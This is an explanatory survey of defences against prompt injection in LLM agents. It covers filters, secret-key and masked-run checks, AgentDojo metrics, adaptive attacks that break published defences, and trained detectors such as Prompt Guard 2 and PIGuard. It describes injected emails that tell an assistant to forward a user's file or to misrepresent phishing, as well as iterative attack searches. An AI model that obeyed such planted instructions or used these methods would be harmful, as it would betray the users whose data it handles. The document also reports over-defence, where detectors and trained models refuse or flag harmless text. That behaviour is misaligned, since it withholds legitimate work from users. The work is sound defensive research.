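# Filters and secret-based defences against prompt injection in LLM agents

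## Prompt injection and the two kinds of defence

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the user's or developer's. The term dates from 2022. The consequences are largest for agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, files or a browser. An agent that follows an attacker's instruction can leak a document or move money.

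Two families of defence leave the agent's model unchanged and add a check outside it. Filters inspect the model's input text, or its reply or action. Secret-knowledge defences detect an attack using a key, a prompt or a procedure that the attacker presumably does not know.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the user, from jailbreaking, in which the user works against the model's designer.

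### The agent loop

An agent is a model plus an ordinary program that runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments. After a tool call, the program runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

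In *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an agent's state after step t is Sₜ = (T, A₁…Aₜ, O₁…Oₜ), where T is the user's task, A₁…Aₜ are the model's actions so far and O₁…Oₜ are the tool outputs. The agent π picks the next action, Aₜ₊₁ = π(Sₜ), and running that action's tool calls produces the next output, Oₜ₊₁. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can write into some of the tool outputs, such as a web page, an email or a file, but nothing else.

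Take a harmless example.

1. A user asks for a summary of today's email.
2. The model calls the inbox tool.
3. The tool returns five emails, and the program appends all five to the prompt. Four are ordinary. The fifth contains a sentence telling the reader's assistant to forward a file from the user's drive to an outside address.
4. The model writes the summary, or it first calls the tool that forwards the file.

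The way the prompt is built does not rule out the second outcome in step 4. In OpenAI's interface, each item in the prompt is labelled with a role that sets how much weight its content should have, with the system's and developer's messages above the user's. But the program does not enforce these weights, which the model learns to respect more or less reliably. By the time the model processes the prompt, the user's request and the fifth email are both part of one sequence of tokens, the numbered word fragments on which a language model works.

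Engineers have fixed the same weakness in older technologies. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s, a new standard fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases have a comparable fix for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form field. Parameterised queries prevent the database engine from interpreting the contents of the field as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that no such fix exists for language models, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks prompt injection may never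 go away entirely, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact instead.

In direct injection, the attacker types into the model's input, for instance to override the developer's instructions to a chatbot. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text in something the agent will later read. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV that a recruiter's model will score. The fifth email is also an indirect injection, and it resembles real cases. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each message contained a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant that summarises the inbox, so that the summary might present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did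 not disclose how widespread the campaign was. Such an attack needs no tool call beyond reading the inbox, because the misleading summary itself causes the harm, so a check that monitors only tool calls would miss it.

### Where the checks sit

The email example has two obvious places for a check. One is after the inbox tool returns the emails but before the model reads them. The other is after the model produces a tool call or reply but before that output takes effect.

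An input filter checks text before the agent reads it. It can be a list of forbidden phrases, a classifier trained on past attacks, or a second language model used to spot instructions. David C is wary of the list because an attacker can rephrase a sentence in endless ways. Whatever its design, an input filter doesn't test whether the agent would obey an email, so it also flags attacks that would have failed.

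The second place to put a filter is at the agent's output. In the example, an output filter would check the call that forwards the file, and might detect that the user asked only for a summary, or it would check the summary before the user sees it. *StepGuard* (2026) takes this approach, using a guard model to judge each step before the tool runs.

Secret-knowledge checks can run before the agent reads an email or inside the agent's own prompt. In the first form, known-answer detection gives a second model the text of the email, a secret key and an instruction to repeat the key. If the model doesn't repeat the key, something in the email has probably overridden the instruction. Zhu and colleagues left known-answer detection out of their comparison because, when the check is in the agent's own prompt, it detects an injection only after the agent has acted.

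MELON works at the second place, using a masked run. The system runs the agent again with the same emails but replaces the user's request with a neutral one. If this second run also produces a call to forward the file, the call can hardly have come from the user's request, so the email is the likely source. The secret consists of the neutral prompt and the rule for comparing the two runs, and is less precisely defined than a key. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the inputs or outputs of the model inside the agent.

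What happens after an alarm is a separate design choice, and it changes what the user gets:

- **Block.** The program refuses the call that forwards the file and lets the agent carry on. The user gets the summary.
- **Redact.** The program removes the fifth email, or the offending sentence, before the model reads it. The user gets a summary with a gap.
- **Stop the task.** The program ends the run. The file is safe and the user gets nothing.

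Research prototypes often respond to an alarm by stopping the task, which is the simplest response to build. But then anyone who can send an email that sets off the alarm can prevent the summary, even if the injection itself fails. Deployed systems can also ask a person. Barracuda, according to Mascellino, recommends human approval for payments and changes to vendors' details.

### Four measures

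Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, scenarios or attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of legitimate user tasks that the agent completes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or tasks that a check flags, and the false negative rate is the share of injected inputs that it passes as clean.

The counts below are invented. They describe an email agent with an input filter that stops the task whenever it raises an alarm.

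| What the testers count | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary tasks without any attack, five harmless emails in each | 100 tasks | 72 completed |
| Harmless emails in those tasks | 500 emails | 20 flagged |
| Injected emails, one in each attack run | 200 emails | 30 passed as clean |
| Attack runs | 200 runs | 12 ended with the file forwarded |

Utility is 72% (72/100). The false positive rate is 4% (20/500), and the false negative rate is 15% (30/200). The attack success rate (ASR) is 6% (12/200), lower than the false negative rate because the agent ignored the injected instruction in 18 of the 30 emails the filter missed.

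The 4% is a rate per email, and the rate per task can be much higher. If the 20 false alarms fell in 20 different tasks, the filter made a fifth of the user's tasks fail, and the agent's own mistakes caused only the other eight failures. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts emails, documents or whole tasks.

An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts and the attacker's goals. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an example with five attack goals, ranging from sending an innocuous email to running a malicious script. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25. Language models give varying answers to identical input, so an attacker who can easily try again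 has better odds than a single-attempt figure suggests. An average also combines goals of very different severity, and a low rate for stealing a user's files may matter more than a high rate for sending a harmless note.

### AgentDojo

Most of the figures for agents come from one test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated workplaces with 74 tools in total, and each workplace has two kinds of task. A user task is legitimate work, such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to a stranger. Testers pair every user task with every injection task in the same workplace, and each pair is one attack scenario.

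| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (chat and web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The simulated inbox, calendar or bank account has placeholders where the testers insert the attack text, at points the agent will read while doing the user's task. After the run, a short program compares the environment before and after to give a yes-or-no answer to questions such as whether the bill was paid or whether the code left the mailbox. Debenedetti and colleagues chose a program over a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

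The evaluation pairs user tasks with attacker goals and produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks solved with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent solves the user's task without doing anything harmful. Targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pairs in which the agent fully meets the attacker's goal. For example, one travel goal requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out personal data. That goal scored 0%, although the agent often did one of the two.

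A low ASR can reflect a model's lack of capability rather than its safety. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found more capable models easier to attack, probably because weak ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. Utility under attack penalises any input filter that stops the task when it detects an injection. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a perfect filter of that kind would score 0%, since every scenario contains an injection and every run would end early. A check on tool calls intervenes only when the agent is about to act on the injection, so it does not end the run when an attack fails.

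Versions of the benchmark also differ. The *AgentDojo* edition in Inspect Evals, an open collection of model tests, has 14 injection tasks in the office suite instead of the original six, which brings the number of pairs to over 900. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a targeted ASR of 47.69% on the original leaderboard and 31.4% in this edition, under the same type of attack. A gap of a few points between two defences from different papers may therefore not show that one is better.

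AgentDojo is still in use. *StepGuard* reports results on it and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and some helpful third-party instructions that the agent should follow. Those instructions make filtering harder, because a filter can no longer treat every instruction in outside text as an attack.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is a text fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on how the defence works or responds. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, because they argued that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular one. They took a modest step towards adaptive attacks themselves by trying four fixed phrasings and counting a scenario as lost if any of them worked. This raised the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points.

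A real adaptive attack can raise the success rate much further. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the existing AgentDojo attacks well, with the strongest succeeding in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three suites without being tuned for them. The model had no added filter, but Nasr and colleagues found that published defences also fail against adaptive attackers.

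Kerckhoffs's principle, which the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. An operator can quickly replace a leaked key but not a leaked design. Known-answer detection fits the principle in theory because its key is small and easy to change, though this doesn't establish whether the key would withstand repeated attempts. A masked run fits less well because much of what it must keep secret is the procedure itself.

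## The 2025 test of twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks adapted to each of twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences in their designers' own tests, but above 90% for most of them against the adaptive attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at USENIX Security 2026.

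The researchers blame the gap on how designers test their defences. Some reuse a fixed set of attack texts that worked on earlier models. Others run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and don't adjust it to the defence. The same thing had happened a decade earlier in research on image classifiers, where variants of known attacks broke one published defence after another.

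### The defences and the attackers

| Class | What the defence does | Defences in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording or markers to the model's prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | Trains the model itself on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | Runs a separate detector on the model's input or output | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
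| Secret knowledge | Relies on something the attacker presumably does not know | DataSentinel, MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaking, so they have little bearing on agents. The other ten target prompt injection. The team tested eight of those on AgentDojo and the other two, StruQ and DataSentinel, on simpler text tasks without tools.

The paper defines three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how a change to the input would affect the output. A black-box attacker with scores can only send inputs and see the probabilities behind each answer. A black-box attacker without scores sees only the finished output. At every level the attacker can use a lot of computing power, because the team wanted to know whether a working attack exists. They don't consider a defence secure just because breaking it takes a moderate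 amount of computation, since a defence that a cluster of ordinary hardware can defeat in 24 hours is far weaker than a good cipher.

In every attack in the study, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores the results and revises the most promising ones for the next round. A program, a language model or a person can do the revising. For each defence, the team chose the method that seemed most likely to work, and they argue that one working method is enough to show a defence is not robust.

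### Results on AgentDojo

Nasr and colleagues ran the automated search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's office, chat and travel suites. They left out the banking suite because they considered it less realistic. The search could query the agent up to 800 times per scenario, and a scenario counted as broken if the search found at least one text that achieved the attacker's goal. For comparison, the team ran one of AgentDojo's standard attack texts as a static attack.

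They tested four models. Three were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The fourth was MetaSecAlign, which is Llama 3.3 70B after extra training against injections. Without any further defence, the results were:

| Model | Utility | Static ASR (scenarios) | Adaptive ASR (scenarios) | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
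| GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The GPT-5 Mini results show most clearly that static tests can mislead. The standard attack text failed in all 80 scenarios, but the search then succeeded in 60 of them. The medians exclude the 20 scenarios where the search failed, so they understate how hard GPT-5 Mini was to attack.

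MetaSecAlign's training cut the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%, but that of adaptive attacks only from 100% to 96%. It also raised the median number of queries the search needed from 14 to 37, which would matter against an attacker who gets only a few tries.

The two prompting defences for agents did little to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, left the adaptive ASR at 99%. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, left it at 95%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences don't make a model more robust. Their figures for GPT-5 Mini don't quite fit this conclusion, because the ASR fell from 75% to 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and to 47% with Spotlighting. The search ran once per scenario, and the team warns that separate runs vary a lot, but 28 points is a large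 difference to attribute to chance. They expect that a bigger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would also achieve a high ASR against GPT-5 Mini. Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so starting new searches would probably help more than running each one longer.

Spotlighting, a prompting defence, also reduced the utility of Llama 3.3 70B from 57% to 39%, but it did not reduce the utility of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 Mini.

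With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 71% of scenarios against PIGuard and in 89% to 94% against the other three classifiers and MELON. A different automated attack got past DataSentinel in every case.

### The human contest

The team also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge was one AgentDojo scenario on one of ten models, with or without one of five defences. Participants typed a text, watched the agent's tool calls as they happened, and tried again. Participants beat every challenge, though they did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was present.

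The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, counting each pairing of defence and model separately. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is lopsided, because it sets the combined efforts of up to several hundred people against a single run of a program. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

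In the contest, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against Prompt Sandwiching with GPT-5 Mini at its medium reasoning setting. This is compatible with the 100% figure, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one submission succeeded, whereas the 0.2% is a share of all submissions, including beginners' attempts and repeated entries. If each submission has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n submissions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.2%, that is 63% after 500 submissions and 98% after 2,000.

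Real attempts are not independent, and a larger contest shows how much this matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply. The success rate per attempt was 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At least one attack succeeded in all 37 scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 13 of the 37 on Claude Opus 4.5.

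Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios would have been broken at least once. Only 35% were, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others or have drawn far fewer attempts. A low success rate per attempt can therefore mean that a model is slightly vulnerable in every scenario or very vulnerable in a few.

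Even within one contest, the success rate depends on the denominator. Participants here could try a text several times before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of judged submissions.

Rates per submission are also a poor way to compare defences. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, adding Spotlighting to one chat scenario raised the rate from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and lowered it from 10.9% to 2.7% on xAI's Grok 4. Participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge, so these changes may reflect who was trying more than the effect of Spotlighting.

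### How far the results reach

The twelve results can't be ranked against each other. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test procedure, so the benchmarks, attacks and definitions of success differ. Only the AgentDojo figures are roughly comparable, because they come from the same scenarios and the same search.

The attacker also saw how the agent responded to each attempt and, in the tests of classifiers, the detector's confidence score. Someone who plants an injection in a stranger's inbox usually sees neither, unless they can practise on the same product. The results are therefore good evidence that working attacks exist, but weaker evidence of how often outsiders would find them.

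Nasr and colleagues left out an important group of defences, of which CaMeL is the best known, that fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside data. An injected email can't add a tool call to a plan that already exists, so the attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. The team, five of whom helped to design CaMeL, argues that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar systems against an attacker who knows their rules, but leaves open whether they would withstand such an attacker.

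The paper advises designers to try hard to break their own defences and to make it easy for others to try, because a failed attack does not prove a defence secure. Automated attacks are useful but can't yet replace people. A language model also can't be the only judge of success, because an automated attacker may learn to produce output that the judge wrongly counts as a success. The team therefore checked its successful attacks by hand. The paper still describes detectors as useful as one layer among several, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

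### An earlier test of eight defences

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with much smaller models earlier in 2025, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested three detectors, four defences that change the model's input and one that retrains the model. Their agents ran on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and they drew 100 test cases from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that simulates the tools' responses.

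Without any defence, the original attacks succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Defences generally lowered these rates, in the best case from 56% to 12%. After Zhan and colleagues adapted the attacks, the success rate was above 50% for every defence on both agents. One detector, a trained classifier, flagged 61% of the original attacks. It flagged 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

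This attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the defence, which is rarely possible with a commercial product. The study also tested each defence alone and did not measure utility. The later test by Nasr and colleagues did not need white-box access to attack agents. Their search used outputs and scores, and it succeeded against large commercial models.

### Tests in 2026

How quickly does an attacker gain from being able to try again? Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured this directly. In each of 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees all the earlier replies, while the defender starts afresh each time. Three models took both roles, in 945 contests or "battles". The ASR is the share of battles that the attacker had won by a given round:

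| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

These figures come from the revised paper. In the abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds. The rate was still rising when the battles ended.

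Repetition alone does not seem to explain the rise. In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same 15 tries but no memory of them won none. Memory also helped the defender in another small experiment, where the ASR fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model remembered earlier rounds.

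Two features of the benchmark limit how well its results apply to agents. Jain and colleagues adjusted the scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which probably makes the first round look safer. The defending models also had no real tools, and the test checked only what they wrote.

A prompting defence can evidently help against some kinds of attack but not others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the original material, and the ASR across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios where the attacks relied on forged authority, but made no difference in one where the attacker wanted a password in the model's context (18 of 45 battles with and without it).

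*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) proposes a rival defence and includes a partial re-test of the twelve. Using the strongest static and the strongest adaptive attack on each existing defence, it measured average attack success rates of 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones on the small open model Qwen3-4B. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all did well against static attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones, though their rates were higher.

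Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tried other search methods on a different set of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Their best attack on GPT-5 with no added defence succeeded in 4.7% of runs. It succeeded at least once in 30% of the scenarios across four separate searches.

Newer training methods may hold up better than those in the 2025 test. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on small models that researchers trained against a deliberately varied set of attacks. Off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against these models in under 0.5% of attempts. Attackers who revised their texts over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of 40 scenarios that the researchers had picked as weak spots. The variety of the training attacks seems to matter more than their number. In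 three of four comparisons, the model trained on the larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack, and the researchers suspect that many of those attacks were rewordings of the same few tricks.

The most recent follow-up is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the 2025 test. The team points out that outsiders can't repeat most adaptive attacks on new models, because researchers withhold the code for fear of misuse. It tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's built-in defences, on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A publicly available attack broke two scenarios, and the team's own attack broke six within 25 queries. In the 2025 test, the search broke half of the scenarios within 13 queries on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks differ, but the newer system looks much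 harder to break on this benchmark.

AgentDojo may be getting too easy, however. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 new scenarios in which the attacker's goal is a harmless but unrelated tool call, so that a model can't resist just by recognising that an action is dangerous. They switched off Google's external defences and let a team of attacking agents share notes. Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models they tested. When the attacking agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted for 150 queries in 87% of scenarios and for the full budget of 320 queries in 66%. It resisted for 150 queries in every scenario when the attackers ran on any of three older Gemini models.

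## Trained classifiers that screen what the agent reads

Four of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025 are filters built around a trained detector. The security company Protect AI released its detector in 2024. Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025, and academic researchers presented PIGuard that July at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google service, so outsiders can't inspect its design or training data. The other three are built in nearly the same way.

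### From text to score

Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are all fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft. DeBERTa belongs to the same family as BERT, which Google released in 2018. Models in this family convert a whole passage at once into a list of numbers that captures much of its meaning, rather than generating text. This makes them fast classifiers that need little compute.

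To build a detector, developers attach a final layer with two outputs, z₀ for "harmless" and z₁ for "injected", and convert these outputs into a score between 0 and 1:

p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

They then train the model on thousands of labelled texts. For each text, the training program calculates a loss, which is −log p if the text is injected and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless, where p is the model's score. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so a harmless text with a score of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for one with a score of 0.5. PIGuard's training data consists of 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injected ones, and the training program went through them three times.

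The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives example scores of 0.001 for a short greeting and 1.000 for a text that openly tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Most real texts of interest fall between these two, so the operator has to choose a threshold, and the filter flags any text whose score reaches it. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed injections. The usual default is 0.5, but *PIGuard onnx*, a third-party repackaging of PIGuard, comes with a recommended threshold of 0.9 because the default blocks too much harmless text.

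Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard accept at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words. Meta advises developers to split anything longer into segments and check each one.

### The makers' own figures for Protect AI's detector and Prompt Guard 2

Protect AI assembled its training data from 22 public datasets and wrote further injections based on research papers, security competitions and users' feedback. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the detector classified 99.93% of the texts in its evaluation set correctly. On 20,000 prompts from datasets that Protect AI had not used in training, accuracy was 95.25%. Recall, the share of injections that the detector flags, was 99.74%, but precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was 91.59%. These three figures imply that about half of the prompts were injections and that the detector flagged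 about 9% of the harmless ones.

The detector handles only English and does not cover jailbreaks. Protect AI also advises against using it on system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to a model, because it produces false positives on them. It may also flag harmless emails in an agent's inbox, since many of them are full of instructions too.

Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to raise fewer false alarms. It comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for their approximate parameter counts. According to the model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the detector flags only texts that explicitly try to override earlier instructions. The first Prompt Guard, from 2024, had a separate label for embedded instructions that a model might follow by accident. Meta dropped that label because it was "too broad to be useful".

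Meta also added a term to the loss that penalises strongly negative "energy" on harmless texts. Energy is usually defined as −log(exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)), where z₀ and z₁ are the model's raw outputs, so it becomes strongly negative when at least one of them is very large. The penalty discourages the model from overfitting to the harmless training examples, which would make it unreliable on unfamiliar harmless text.

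In Meta's private test for direct jailbreaks, with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless texts raise an alarm, recall rose from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard to 88.7% for the smaller new model and 97.5% for the larger one. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, changed much less. On English text, it rose from 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard to 0.998 for the larger new model. A detector with an AUC close to 1 can therefore still miss about four in five attacks at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

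That test used jailbreaks, so it is only indirect evidence about emails and web pages. Meta also compared detectors for agents on AgentDojo, with each detector's threshold set to reduce utility by 3%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model prevented 81.2% of attacks, the smaller one 78.4%, and Protect AI's detector 22.2%. The attacks were not tailored to the detectors, and Meta warns on the same model card that attackers may develop ways around Prompt Guard.

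*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents Prompt Guard 2 as a jailbreak detector and one of three layers in a system that Meta runs in production. The second layer, still experimental at the time, uses a language model to inspect the agent's reasoning for signs that it has departed from the user's goal. The paper recommends this layer for indirect injections in general. The third layer checks code that the agent writes.

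### Over-defence and PIGuard

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the injected text in its training data from the harmless text. If the word "ignore" is common in the injected text and rare in the harmless text, the classifier can reduce its loss by reacting to the word alone, and will then flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, use the term over-defence for flagging harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks.

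The detailed figures come from the preprint, *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), which used an earlier name for the same detector. To measure over-defence, the researchers built NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless texts. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining 113 words, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

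They tested detectors on NotInject, on other harmless texts and on attacks from two existing collections:

| Detector | NotInject texts passed | Other harmless texts passed | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to judge the text | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
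| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The first Prompt Guard caught almost every attack because it flagged almost everything. Protect AI's detector caught fewer than half of the attacks, though it had caught 99.74% in its maker's own test on unfamiliar data. Only the texts differed between the two tests, so a maker's recall figure is a poor guide to how well a classifier will do on somebody else's email.

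PIGuard's remedy for over-defence starts with a detector that has already gone through ordinary training.

1. The researchers feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any token that the detector flags must be one that it has learned to distrust.
2. GPT-4o-mini writes 1,000 harmless texts around random combinations of these tokens.
3. The researchers add the texts to the training data and train a new detector from scratch.

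The share of NotInject texts the detector passed rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks it flagged rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Training from scratch was important, because when Li and Liu instead continued training the existing detector on the new texts, it passed only 68.1% of NotInject. A more general technique for unlearning such shortcuts did nearly as well on NotInject, at 86.7%, but cut the share of attacks flagged to 65.5%.

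According to the preprint's abstract, PIGuard outperforms the best existing model by 30.8% (30.4% in the ACL version). This is a relative improvement. PIGuard averaged 83.5% and Protect AI's detector 63.8%, a gap of about 20 percentage points. The comparison covers only open models. Lakera Guard averaged 77.2%, and GPT-4o did slightly better than PIGuard at 85.5%, but took nearly eight seconds per text, compared with PIGuard's 15 milliseconds.

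The gain on NotInject may also not carry over to agents. The same small language model wrote both the 1,000 corrective texts and the test set, from similar instructions and with the same pattern of one to three suspicious words. Li and Liu did not train on NotInject itself, but the two sets probably resemble each other more than either resembles a real inbox. They acknowledge that NotInject may not reflect the variety of real harmless text, particularly in specialised fields such as medicine and finance.

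Prompt Guard 2 seems to have largely avoided over-defence in a different way, by defining attacks narrowly. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* lists a false positive rate of 3.2% on NotInject, where the first version flagged over 99% of the texts. The drawback of the narrow definition is that the classifier can miss many attacks. According to the same page, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 97% of the attacks in one collection, but on another its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.24. If none of its alarms were false, that score would mean it caught about 13% of the injections.

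Over-defence also affects models trained to resist injections without a separate filter. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding a single suspicious token to a harmless prompt raised such models' rate of false refusals by up to 50%. Placing a harmless task late in the prompt, where injected text often sits, had an even larger effect, raising refusals from below 10% to as much as 90%.

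### The re-test on AgentDojo

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, Nasr and colleagues got these results for the four filters:

| Filter | Utility | Static ASR (scenarios) | Adaptive ASR (scenarios) | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
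| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

The undefended agent completed 72 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. It completed 70 with Prompt Guard 2, 57 with Model Armor, and 38 with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard.

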